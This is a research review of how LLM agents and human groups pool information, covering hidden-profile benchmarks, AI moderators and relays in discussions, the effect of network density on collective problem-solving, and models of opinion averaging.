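An agent can answer every request and still leave out what the others need, for example by reporting a conclusion instead of the evidence. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, work out when this does harm. Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent puts the chance that the delivery matches the order at 50%, whichever type it saw. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, although both are correct, but they can settle the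 question by exchanging the connector types.

Agents can pool their information by sharing only probabilities when each has independent evidence about the same thing. Suppose a fault has a 50% chance beforehand, and three agents each read a different sensor that is right 70% of the time. If all three sensors signal a fault, each agent reports 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the three odds gives about 12.7 to 1, or 93%, the same probability the raw readings imply. Averaging the reports would give only 70%.

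Chu and Shen define the *reporting loss* as the smallest prediction error achievable from the agents' probabilities, minus the smallest achievable from all their evidence. They measure error by logarithmic loss, which penalises giving a low probability to what happens. The reporting loss is zero for the sensors and one bit for the connectors, which is the difference between certainty and a coin toss. In a harder version of the connector task, with several product specifications to compare, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the specifications gave 60.

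Chu and Shen's third task shows when it helps to ask first. One agent has an error code and another has a manual with 16 or 64 entries. With messages limited to 64 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3.5-27B answered all 100 cases correctly when the first agent began by sending the code, but only 74 when the second had to send entries without knowing the code. A more compact format, which fitted the whole manual into the message, removed the advantage. With 1,024 entries, the model got three of 25 cases wrong even after receiving the complete manual, until it had more room to reason.

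Agents that work together for a long time usually pass on summaries, and an accurate summary can still mislead. In one task written by Imel and colleagues, a supplier of hospital scanners passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that mentions only the inspections would be accurate but could lead the agents to choose the wrong supplier.

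Imel and colleagues tested which facts such notes should keep. They had scripted agents state every HiddenBench fact, cut the notes to about 60% of full length, and asked a fresh copy of the model to decide from the notes alone. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 51% of the time from its own summary and 88% of the time from notes that kept the facts that the fewest agents had stated.

Keeping the rarest facts works on HiddenBench because the decisive facts there are always private. In 480 new tasks, Imel and colleagues varied whether the helpful or the misleading facts were private. In these tasks, keeping the rarest facts was no better on average than keeping facts at random, and when only the misleading facts were private, accuracy fell to between 18% and 40%, depending on the model. Keeping facts relevant to the decision worked better on average, but it failed in the classic hidden profile, because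 the misleading facts are relevant too. Any remedy tested only on HiddenBench should therefore be treated with caution, since a procedure that favours new or rare information will look good on a test where such information always supports the right answer.

Notes that name the agents who stated each fact can also distort decisions. In the classic hidden profile, removing the names raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, from 73% to 97%. With the names included, the model gave extra weight to facts that several agents had stated, even though those agents were only repeating the same fact sheet.

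### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The 15 models in the original study date from 2025 or earlier. Since then, the gap on HiddenBench has almost closed for strong models that follow a good procedure, but not for those that simply talk.

| Model | Study | Plain discussion | All the facts | With a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models up to 2025 | Li and colleagues | 30% | 81% | – |
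| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Li and colleagues | 67% | 98% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Babu and colleagues | 38% | 91% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Babu and colleagues | 43% | 95% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Imel and colleagues | 25% | 90% | – |

In plain discussion, the three DeepSeek models from 2026 scored 52 to 65 points lower than they did with all the facts. The average gap in the original study was 51 points. A fresh copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did worse after reading the full transcript (26% correct) than with no notes at all (36%). An automatic text search found that only 1.7% of the private facts were stated in full. The search misses paraphrases, so the agents may have mentioned more, but clearly not enough. They had only two rounds of short messages, with the model's extended reasoning switched off.

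Such details of the set-up can matter more than the model. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B scored 64% on HiddenBench in Chen and colleagues' experiments but 15% in plain discussion in Babu and colleagues' experiments. Because scores for the same model can differ this much, comparing scores from separate studies cannot show whether newer models share information more readily.

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared some newer models under the same conditions, on one hidden profile. All the GPT-5.5 agents reached the right answer, and none of the Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents did. The scores are all multiples of one third, which suggests a single group of three agents per condition, so this is little more than an anecdote. When messages had to be short, adding advice from theories of good teamwork lowered the share of GPT-5.5 agents with the right answer from 100% to zero. Agents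 given this advice sometimes treated it as a reason to be polite and agree early. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

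## AI moderators and relays in human discussions

A developer can program AI agents to state their facts before they choose. In a human committee, an AI system can instead follow the conversation and prompt people as they talk. In two large experiments on hidden profiles, AI moderators that did not know the answer got people to share more facts, but decisions improved in only one of the experiments.

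### An assistant that chooses when to speak

Córdova, Chiang and their colleagues ran the experiment that resembles our hiring committee. They told 138 groups of three that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each, but only one of A's four appeared on everyone's sheet. A looked best on one member's sheet, B on another's and C on the third's. Members kept their sheets during a text chat of at least five minutes and then voted separately. They earned a bonus only if all three chose A.

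A third of the groups had no assistant. In another third, each member had an assistant whose messages nobody else saw, and in the rest, one assistant wrote to the whole group. Every ten seconds the system checked for new messages, and when it found one, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help at that moment.

| Intervention | What raised its score | Participants who saw it (private help) | Participants who saw it (group-wide help) |
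|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Several topics at once, or people repeating themselves | 98% | 100% |
| Nudge | A member silent for eight to ten messages, or naming no specific attribute | 22% | 59% |
| Devil's advocate | Quick agreement without objections or alternatives | 56% | 76% |

If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. The system discarded the message and started again if somebody had posted in the meantime. A summary listed the ratings that members had mentioned so far and counted the exceptional ones for each candidate. A nudge invited someone to say more, and a devil's advocate message argued for a rival to the current favourite.

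The assistants saw the ratings only if someone typed them into the chat. But the group-wide assistant's instructions listed which member had information on which attributes, so it could, for example, direct questions about teaching to the right person. Most committees have no such list, and the earlier research on people suggests that having one helps.

### Better information or easier agreement

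Córdova and colleagues found that all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups without an assistant (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 groups with either kind of assistant (56.5%). The odds of success were 2.7 times as high with an assistant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true benefit could be slight or very large.

Each group held six private facts about candidate A. Groups without help mentioned 1.7 of them on average, and groups with the group-wide assistant mentioned 2.3, a significant increase that still left out more than half. Groups with private assistants mentioned 1.9, an increase that could easily be due to chance, but their success rate rose just as much as with the group-wide assistant.

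So something other than disclosure must have contributed. Groups with either kind of help sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice and voted unanimously far more often. The numbers of unanimous groups in the table are derived from the published odds ratios. The last row counts groups in which at least two members could tell from their own sheets and the chat that A had the most exceptional ratings.

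| Out of 46 groups in each condition | No help | Private help | Group-wide help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted unanimously | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Voted unanimously for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |
| At least two members could see that A was ahead | 18 | 13 | 23 |

Unanimous groups were right about as often with an assistant as without one, so nearly all of the gain came from more groups agreeing. This is hard to interpret because a group that chose A by two votes to one counted as a failure. An assistant could raise the success rate just by getting the outvoted member to join the other two.

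Better information seems to explain little of the gain. If the groups with group-wide help had turned what their members could see into correct votes at the same rate as groups without help, about 16 or 17 of them would have succeeded instead of 26. Among the groups without help, 15 succeeded. For private help, the same calculation predicts no gain. These estimates are rough because some of the rates come from only a handful of groups.

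However, most of the extra agreements were correct. Compared with the groups that had no help, 14 or 15 more groups agreed in each assisted condition, and 11 more agreed on A, the best candidate. If people had settled on any candidate just to finish, only about a third of the extra agreements would have been correct. The summaries may explain this, since counting exceptional ratings was the way to find the best candidate. An assistant cannot find the best candidate this way for a committee whose members disagree about what makes a good professor.

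The experiment doesn't show which intervention mattered, because every assistant could use all three. It also doesn't show whether objections an AI system is assigned to raise work as well as a member's sincere ones. Participants preferred the group-wide assistant on seven of eight survey items, and some participants with private assistants disliked that each member received different messages.

### Why a larger experiment found no better decisions

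*Bringing Everyone to the Table* describes an experiment in which 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three cities for a sporting event. Together, the 30 facts about the cities clearly favoured Eldoron, but each member's sheet listed only some of them and favoured Myloria. Groups had either no help, a written reminder to share information, a sixth participant as an untrained moderator, or GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as moderator. Neither kind of moderator knew any of the facts beforehand.

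Groups moderated by GPT-4o did share more facts, 2.9 more than groups without a moderator and about 2.5 more than groups with a human moderator. GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human moderators. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without a moderator.

The additional facts did not lead to better choices. The table compares the groups' choices with the choices they would have made by adding one point for each good fact they mentioned and subtracting one for each bad fact.

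| Help | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 48% | 21% |
| Human moderator | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o moderator | 63% | 23% |

The differences in the last column could be due to chance. With 70 groups in each of the two conditions, a rough 95% range for the effect of GPT-4o runs from 23 percentage points worse than no help to 6 points better. A gain of 24 points, like the one in the hiring experiment, is therefore very unlikely on this task.

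The results differ partly because the city groups had little trouble agreeing. In about 90% of them, all five members reported the same group decision. Only half of the hiring groups without help voted unanimously, so the assistants had much more room there to raise the success rate by promoting agreement.

The members' starting preferences also differed. Every hiring group included one person whose sheet favoured the right candidate, while nobody in the city groups began with a reason to argue for Eldoron. The city groups also had to decide how much friendly residents or high humidity should count. Facts about Myloria were 86% more strongly associated with the choice between the two cities than facts about Eldoron. This fits the experiments by Faulmüller and others, in which people discounted facts that conflicted with their first preference. GPT-4o's tally of pros and cons didn't settle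 how much each one mattered.

GPT-4o also moderated differently from the human moderators, posting every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed it. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans. Participants rated it better than the humans at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting, and some felt rushed or singled out. It was not instructed to challenge the group's favourite option and had no list of who knew what.

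Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. But better-timed requests for facts would probably not have been enough in the city task, since 63% of the GPT-4o groups had already mentioned enough facts to favour Eldoron. The shared first preference and the freedom to discount unwelcome facts are more likely causes. A well-timed devil's advocate might have helped with both.

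### How a moderator can shift a decision

A moderator that doesn't have the answer can still influence which answer a group reaches. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of their two studies, 225 groups each held three five-minute discussions: one without a moderator, one with an AI moderator that summarised, and one with an AI that asked questions and tried to prevent hasty agreement.

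Neither moderator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. The typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first-round discussion. Most participants still preferred having a moderator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. In the transcripts, however, participants took slightly fewer turns, and those turns were no more evenly distributed.

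The moderators did change where some of the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning moderator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising moderator. Parisi and colleagues suggest that a moderator could make one person's unusual split a starting point for everyone by restating it. They had not planned this analysis, which covered nine charities, in advance, so the result needs repeating. It is still a reason for caution about AI moderators in discussions that have no correct answer to check the outcome against, including political ones.

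### Relays between small groups

While a moderator helps people within one conversation, Louis Rosenberg's relays link several small conversations into what he calls a *conversational swarm*. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024), Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues divided groups of about 35 people into seven subgroups of five and put an AI agent in each. The agent followed its subgroup's text chat and passed important points to agents in other subgroups, which worked them into their own conversations. The agents were not supposed to add ideas of their own.

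A later version, described in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026), selects the points more carefully. Each point consists of a forecast, the reasons for or against it, and an estimate of how confident people seem. The software chooses only among points that a subgroup has not yet encountered, which Rosenberg intends as a way to challenge the subgroup's prevailing opinion.

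Such a network has few direct links between people. In a group of 35, only 70 of the 595 possible pairs (12%) share a subgroup. But any agent can pass a point to any other, so an idea can travel from one person to anyone else in three steps. This structure could keep one forceful speaker from dominating the group while still spreading good arguments. It also gives the software great influence over what people hear, and the agents can't pass on a private fact until somebody mentions it.

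The software also estimates from the chat how strongly people support each option and selects the one with the most support as the group's answer, so the participants never vote.

### What the swarm experiments compare

Swarms answered 80.5% of questions correctly on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. They had four minutes per question. People working alone averaged 45.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues also simulated a vote by repeatedly drawing people from those who had worked alone and sorting them into six subgroups. They took the most popular answer in each subgroup, then the most popular of those answers. This vote was right 64.1% of the time.

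The swarms therefore did better than an independent vote, but the simulated voters had neither relays nor any conversation, so the comparison can't show that the relays helped. If each person has a 45.7% chance of solving a question, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five people solves it is 1 − 0.543⁵, or 95%. On the harder half of the test, where individuals averaged 29.5%, it is 83%, compared with the swarms' score of 70.1%. Both probabilities would be somewhat lower in practice because real questions vary in difficulty, but an ordinary discussion among five people might do as well as the swarm if whoever sees the pattern can usually convince the other four.

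In the Big Think essay, Rosenberg writes that the swarms outperformed every member of their own teams. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared the swarms with a separate sample of people who took the test alone.

Other studies have compared swarms with ordinary group chat, mainly on participation. Rosenberg and colleagues report that 48 people discussing AI's effect on jobs contributed 51% more content in a swarm, and that the gap between the most and least talkative was 37% smaller. In *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation*, groups of 75 preferred the swarm to a traditional text chat. Dividing a large chat room into small groups could produce much of this benefit without relays, since each person has fewer others to wait for. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite a test of accuracy in which 245 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar. The swarm's error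 was half that of the survey average, but this could owe a lot to luck because the test used only one jar.

The basketball forecasts in the 2026 study provide a longer record. Over 12 weeks, swarms of 25 to 30 fans predicted which team would beat the bookmakers' point spread, a handicap meant to make each game an even bet. They were right on 31 of 50 games (62%). A group that guessed would do at least this well about 6% of the time. Regular participants averaged 52% on their own. Everybody made a private prediction before each discussion, but Rosenberg and colleagues do not compare the swarm with a majority vote of those predictions.

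*New Study*, an announcement by Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, promotes this result as evidence that its teams outperform prediction markets. The favourites on the prediction market Polymarket were right in 54.8% of the same games. But the paper's statistical test against Polymarket uses a swarm accuracy of 68%, which leaves out the 12 games that participants discussed least. The swarms got only five of those right. Even with this favourable selection, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

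### A controlled test of a different kind of agent

The company's best controlled experiment tests a different use of AI, an agent that searches the web for facts a discussion seems to lack. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested the agent with groups of four or five baseball fans. For each game, a random half of the groups had the agent. The groups swapped conditions for the next question, so differences between groups or games were unlikely to explain the result.

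Groups with the agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without it. Groups with the agent correctly predicted whether total runs would exceed the bookmakers' figure 41.2% of the time, compared with 44.9% for groups without it. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the agent helps only people who already know something about the task. However, the difference in the agent's effect between the two kinds of question fell just short of statistical significance.

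Luck may also have contributed to the gain on winners. Going by the bookmakers' odds, 56.2% of the winners picked by groups with the agent should have been right, compared with 55.1% for groups without it. So either the agent helped people notice something the odds had missed, or it barely improved their picks and more games happened to go their way.

Unlike the assistants in the hiring experiment, this agent brought in facts that nobody in the group had, so its success is weak evidence about whether moderation or relays help people pool what they already know.

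Nearly all the evidence for conversational swarms comes from Unanimous AI. Three of the four researchers on each of the intelligence-test, basketball and baseball papers work for the company, and all three studies used its platform or agents. The same alternating design could test the relays. Subgroups would discuss some questions with the relays on and others with them off, and the software would combine their answers the same way in both cases. No such experiment seems to have been published.

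## How dense connections affect the search for solutions

A moderator or relay mainly helps people share what they already know. A team designing a timetable or a model of student drop-out must use trial and error to find a solution that nobody knows yet. Finding a good solution too early can harm this search, because everyone may copy it and stop looking for a better one.

Simulations have long predicted that dense networks fail in this way on hard problems. Some experiments on people have confirmed the prediction, and others have contradicted it. Much seems to depend on what the links carry and what people can do with the solutions they see.

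### How copying can trap a group

Researchers picture the possible solutions to a problem as a landscape. Each point is a solution, its height is the solution's quality, and neighbouring points differ by one small change. If the landscape has a single peak, anyone who keeps accepting small improvements will reach the top. A *rugged* landscape has many local peaks, which are solutions that no small change can improve even though better ones exist elsewhere. Landscapes become rugged when the parts of a solution interact, so a change that helps in one combination hurts in another.

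Suppose three analysts are building the drop-out model and can include any combination of three variables: attendance, grades and distance from home. These are invented scores for the eight possible models.

| Variables in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Attendance | 60 |
| Grades | 45 |
| Distance | 50 |
| Attendance and grades | 42 |
| Attendance and distance | 45 |
| Grades and distance | 80 |
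| All three | 55 |

The model that uses only attendance is a local peak, since adding a variable or dropping attendance lowers its score. Suppose each analyst starts with a different single variable. If they compare scores immediately and copy the best, all three will use attendance. Their average score rises from 52 to 60, but none of them can then improve their model with a single change.

If each analyst tries one random change before comparing, the two who started with grades and distance each have a one in three chance of finding the 80-point model. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (2/3)², or 56%, and the others can then copy it.

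The analysts need to exploit good models as well as explore new ones, because the 80-point model is of little use to the team if only one analyst knows about it.

### The hare and the tortoise

In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2005, final version 2007), Lazer and Friedman simulated how a network affects this balance. Solutions in their model are strings of zeros and ones. How much each digit adds to the score depends on some of the other digits, which makes the landscape rugged. They divide each solution's score by the best possible score and raise the result to the eighth power. A solution with 90% of the maximum then counts for 43%, and one with 80% counts for 17%, so most solutions are mediocre and very few are good.

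The agents start with random strings and then repeat three steps:

1. Each agent looks at its neighbours' current solutions.
2. If the best of these beats its own, the agent copies the whole string.
3. Otherwise, the agent changes one digit of its own string and keeps the change only if the score rises.

In a fully connected group, all the agents see the best early solution at once and copy it. They then all try small changes to that solution, and soon none of them can improve it. In a lattice, where agents see only their neighbors, a solution takes many rounds to spread through the group. Meanwhile, distant agents keep improving different solutions, and some of these turn out to be better.

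Lazer and Friedman found that better connected groups did better at first but worse in the long run. When information moved faster along the same links, the effect was similar.

The simulated agents are simpler than people. They never accept a temporary loss or combine parts of two solutions, and they always copy the highest-scoring solution they see. The experiments on people differ in how closely they reproduce these rules.

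### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for oil. Each player could see the choices and results of three others, and Mason and Watts arranged these links in eight ways. Groups did better when their links let information reach everyone in fewer steps. Members of these groups also explored more, whereas Lazer and Friedman's well-connected agents had explored less.

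Everyone had three links in all eight arrangements, so the density was always 20%. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of path length but provides little evidence about the effect of adding links.

Brackbill and Centola (2020) got the opposite result in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics and gave them prediction problems, such as forecasting a large company's weekly sales. That problem had 14 variables to include or leave out, so there were 2¹⁴ (16,384) possible models. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem from the same starting models. One group was fully connected. The other was connected in a ring, with each person seeing only the two nearest members on each side. The ring's density was 44% in the seven trials with groups of ten and 21% in the trial with groups of 20.

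In each of 15 rounds, people added a variable to their model, removed one, or copied someone else's whole model. After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the sparser ones, largely because 64% of people in the fully connected groups had copied the best model available. By the end, the sparser group had a better top model and a better average in all eight trials. In four trials it found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. If the network made no difference, one kind of group would win all eight trials with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

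Members of the denser and sparser groups explored equally often. But good models spread more slowly in the sparser groups, so their members' models stayed more varied, and these groups found 36% more distinct solutions.

The software rejected any change that lowered a person's score, so people behaved much like Lazer and Friedman's agents. Brackbill and Centola also ran simulations in which agents sometimes moved to worse solutions at random, and the sparser networks still did better.

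Density alone may not explain the result, because members of fully connected groups saw only the four best models in the group, a limit meant to keep the amount of information equal. The experiment therefore compared a group-wide leader board with a view of four neighbours whose models might be good or bad. A shared AI assistant that kept posting the team's best draft would probably act like the leader board, even if the team had few other links.

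### Why the experiments disagree

Ruggedness matters, because early copying does no harm when every path leads to the same peak. But it probably can't explain this disagreement, since Mason and Watts deliberately used a landscape with features that researchers thought would favour slow networks. How people could explore may matter more. The data scientists could change only one variable at a time, so copying was their only way to make a long jump. The oil players could try any point on the map, so anyone who had copied a mediocre location could still leave it.

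Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, propose that the effect of dense connections depends on whom people copy. They simulated 100 agents searching among 32,768 (2¹⁵) solutions. Each agent looked at three of its contacts and considered either the best of their solutions or the most common one. It switched if that solution beat its own, and otherwise tried changing one digit of its own solution. Agents that followed the majority also tried a one-digit change when all three contacts had different solutions.

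Following the majority delays the spread of a new solution, compared with copying the best solution among one's contacts. Suppose 10% of a fully connected group has found the best solution so far, and each agent checks three randomly chosen contacts. An agent that copies the best needs only one contact to have the solution, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. An agent that follows the majority needs at least two, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 3%. Once half the group has the solution, the two probabilities are 88% and 50%. Agents that follow the majority therefore keep exploring early on but can still adopt a good solution later.

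On the same rugged landscape, sparse networks did better than efficient ones when agents copied the best performer, but efficient networks did better when agents followed the majority. Following the majority also worked better than copying the best performer in every network. Small samples mattered, because agents that looked at nine contacts instead of three converged too early.

This fits the two human experiments fairly well. The data scientists had a leaderboard and a cash incentive to copy the best. Mason and Watts's players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared. But Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that nobody knows exactly which strategies those players used. More people also gather at good locations, so a player who copies high scores can look like one who copies the crowd.

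People can also get advice through their links, which may help them improve a solution without abandoning it. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated groups of 16 agents with different skills. Each skill lets an agent see some possible improvements that others miss. An agent that copies adopts the best solution among its neighbours. An agent that collaborates keeps its own solution and learns what improvements to it its neighbours' skills reveal.

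Akçakır and colleagues varied density from 12.5% (a line of agents) to 100%. As density rose, average performance fell when agents only copied and rose when they only collaborated. Compared with the same agents working alone, groups that only copied found worse best solutions. Groups that only collaborated found better ones, but their weaker members lagged behind. Fully connected groups could avoid this by collaborating for the first rounds and copying afterwards, once they had little left to discover.

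The model favours collaboration because advice is always correct and, in the main version, agents give up nothing to get it. Limiting how many neighbours an agent could consult reduced the gains from dense links but kept the main pattern. The model also doesn't explain Mason and Watts's result very well, since their players saw one another's locations and scores but got no expert advice on how to improve their own. Akçakır and colleagues suggest an experiment that limits people to copying. The data-science competitions had already come close to this, and the slower networks did better in them.

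### Searching for facts and for theories

Many real problems require a group to collect evidence before it can propose a solution. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) used a detective task to separate these two steps. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, and where, when and against what target. Each person began with two clues and could search for more once a minute, pass clues to neighbours and look up the neighbours' current answers. People earned money for each minute they had a correct answer on record, but did not learn during the game which answers were correct.

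The study varied *clustering*, the extent to which a person's contacts are also in contact with one another. It compared four networks over 51 runs. The first was four tight teams of four with a few links between them. The second had some of those links rearranged to create shortcuts, which reduced clustering. The third was a hierarchy of tight teams, and the fourth was a ring.

People in the four tight teams repeated less of one another's searching than people in the ring or the network with shortcuts. They could see which clues their colleagues had and look for others. But they also copied more answers, and their groups proposed about six fewer distinct theories (a typical group produced 35 to 40). When people in clustered positions copied, they were also more likely to copy a wrong answer.

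The tight teams still earned the most. The network with shortcuts earned roughly 9% less and the ring 17% less. The hierarchy also earned less, but its smaller gap could be due to chance. In this task, the benefit of finding more facts apparently outweighed the loss of alternative theories. A problem with plenty of evidence and many plausible explanations could give the opposite result.

| Experiment | What people saw of others' work | Density | Which network did better |
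|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Watts | Locations and scores | 20% throughout | Shorter paths |
| Brackbill and Centola | Models and scores | 21% or 44%, against 100% | Sparser |
| Shore and colleagues | Clues and answers, without scores | 13% to 24% | More clustered |

Only Brackbill and Centola compared sparse groups with fully connected ones. Shore and colleagues argue that the older results are more consistent when compared by clustering instead of speed. Lazer and Friedman's fully connected groups, which had the highest clustering possible, explored less than their less clustered groups, and Mason and Watts's players explored less when their contacts were also connected to each other.

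Shore and colleagues suggest that people should share raw facts widely while gathering information but keep their working theories to themselves. They did not test this, but it fits the hidden-profile experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in which groups that exchanged facts before preferences chose correctly far more often. An AI assistant could apply this by posting new evidence to everyone at once and holding back members' proposed answers until later.

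### Taking breaks from one another

A group can also limit copying by meeting less often, without changing who talks to whom. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked people to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map (the travelling salesperson problem). Participants had 17 rounds to work on each map, with up to 50 seconds per round. They were in groups of three, whose members saw each other's latest routes in every round, in every third round or never.

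| Contact | Found the best route | Distinct routes per group | Average route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | Shorter |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | Shorter |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | Longer |

The 15-point difference between intermittent and constant contact was statistically significant after adjusting for the map, people's ability and other factors. The difference between intermittent contact and no contact could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people in intermittent contact find the best route more often than people working alone.

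Routes were significantly worse on average when people never saw each other's work than when they had intermittent or constant contact, which gave about equally good averages. Each group's best route, whether or not it was the shortest possible, was significantly shorter with intermittent contact or none than with constant contact. Groups with intermittent contact therefore had both the good average of constant contact and the good best routes of independent work.

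Copying better routes can explain why the weaker members improved, but not why the leaders did, since they had no better route to copy. In the rounds when leaders saw their partners' work, they changed their own routes to include parts of their partners'. After two rounds of working apart, partners had more good parts to offer, even when their routes were worse overall. Lazer and Friedman's agents could not combine parts of different solutions, because they copied only whole ones.

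People in constant contact were often close to the best route but seldom reached it. In 18.5% of their rounds, they had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right while their group had not yet found the best route. They improved from there 2.9% of the time. People with intermittent contact were in this position less often (10.6% of rounds) but improved 8.9% of the time.

Bernstein and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a button that reloaded a person's own best route. Intermittent contact no longer had an advantage. Groups found the best route in 39.1% of trials with constant contact, 39.3% with intermittent contact and 38.1% with none. The button improved the average route but made people explore less, much as seeing their partners' work had done. They tried 20% to 29% fewer distinct routes.

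An always-on AI assistant that keeps the latest draft in view gives a group both constant contact and a saved best solution, so scheduling breaks between meetings might do little unless the assistant also stopped showing the draft. Nobody seems to have tested such breaks with AI assistants. Bernstein and colleagues expect no benefit from breaks on easy problems, or on problems so irregular that borrowing part of a good solution doesn't help.

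### Mixed groups searching for a word

People and AI systems may also explore differently, so the members of a group could matter as much as the links between them. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HiddenBench, tested this with a word game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and received a score for how close each guess was in meaning. The hidden word scored about 202, but players didn't know the maximum. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. Usually a new player took over each round and saw the best guess so far.

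In the mixed games, the researchers randomly assigned each round to a person or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with about half going to each. The people did not know that AI agents might be playing. The researchers averaged each round's best score over all rounds and games.

Mixed groups averaged 87.8, significantly more than all-human groups, while all-AI groups averaged 65.3. The average covers all ten rounds, so it reflects early progress as well as the final result. The all-human groups improved sharply around the seventh and eighth rounds and had caught up by the last two, so the mixed groups' advantage over them was mainly speed.

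The all-AI groups got stuck. According to a language model's classification of the players' strategies, Gemini stayed close to the best previous guess in 99% of rounds, however poor that guess was. People searched more widely when the guess they received was bad and stayed closer to it when it was good. In an average all-AI game, 37% of the words were unique, compared with 58% in mixed games and 86% when one person played all ten rounds alone. Despite this variety, people playing alone scored lower than groups of people who passed on their best guess.

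AI agents scored considerably better in games with people than in all-AI games, probably because people gave them better places to start from. People scored about the same with or without AI. Part of the benefit came from combining different kinds of player. Games that mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 72.8, more than either model alone but well below the games that mixed people and AI. Making Gemini's output more random increased the variety of its guesses but not its scores. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may search differently.

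The result supports the hope that people and AI systems have complementary strengths, but it doesn't show that they should be more tightly connected, because Li and colleagues used the same chain in every group and passed on one guess and its score at a time. The exceptions were a few all-AI games in which each player saw the full history of earlier guesses, and the scores hardly changed. The game therefore suggests that a group with very few links can still converge too early if its members all search in the same narrow way.

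### Mixed groups writing stories

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) studied a search with no correct answer. Hemmatian and colleagues cite this storytelling experiment as evidence that mixed groups can preserve variety. Every position on a five-by-five grid began with the same short story about a man who had lost his key. In each of 25 rounds, a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o chose a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. Other people then rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured variety by how little the stories' wording overlapped.

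| Network | Average creativity rating | Average variety (0 to 1) | Change in variety from first to last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 0.82 | Not reported |
| AI only | 3.57 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | 0.86 | +0.10 |

The mixed network began with about as little variety as the all-human one and ended with the most. People tended to keep the man, the cat and the key, while GPT-4o dropped them and drifted towards stories about space. In the mixed network, these habits partly offset each other. But readers found its stories no more creative than those from people alone, and both much less creative than the all-AI stories. Variety and quality can therefore change independently, and an increase in either doesn't show that the group has searched better.

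Judging by the number of stories, each condition had just one network. Stories within a network build on one another, so a single popular theme could have shaped much of the result. The grid also stayed the same throughout, so Shiiku and colleagues tested the effect of who was in the network, not how densely it was connected. They suggest studying groups whose members can form and change their own links.

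## How influence changes group estimates when an AI is a common source

People looking for a shorter route can measure each one they try. A committee forecasting a candidate's grant income can't check its guesses this way, so its members may adjust their guesses towards one another's. The final forecast then depends on who listens to whom. An AI that everyone consults can change the forecast even if it adds no information of its own, because it affects how far each person's opinion spreads.

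### How repeated averaging creates influence

The standard model of this process comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot (1974). Each member starts with an estimate and, in every round, replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates they see, which may include their own. The weights are fixed and represent how much attention the member gives to each estimate's source. If every opinion can reach everyone, directly or through others, the estimates normally settle on a single number. There are exceptions, such as two people who adopt each other's last estimate in every round and so swap forever.

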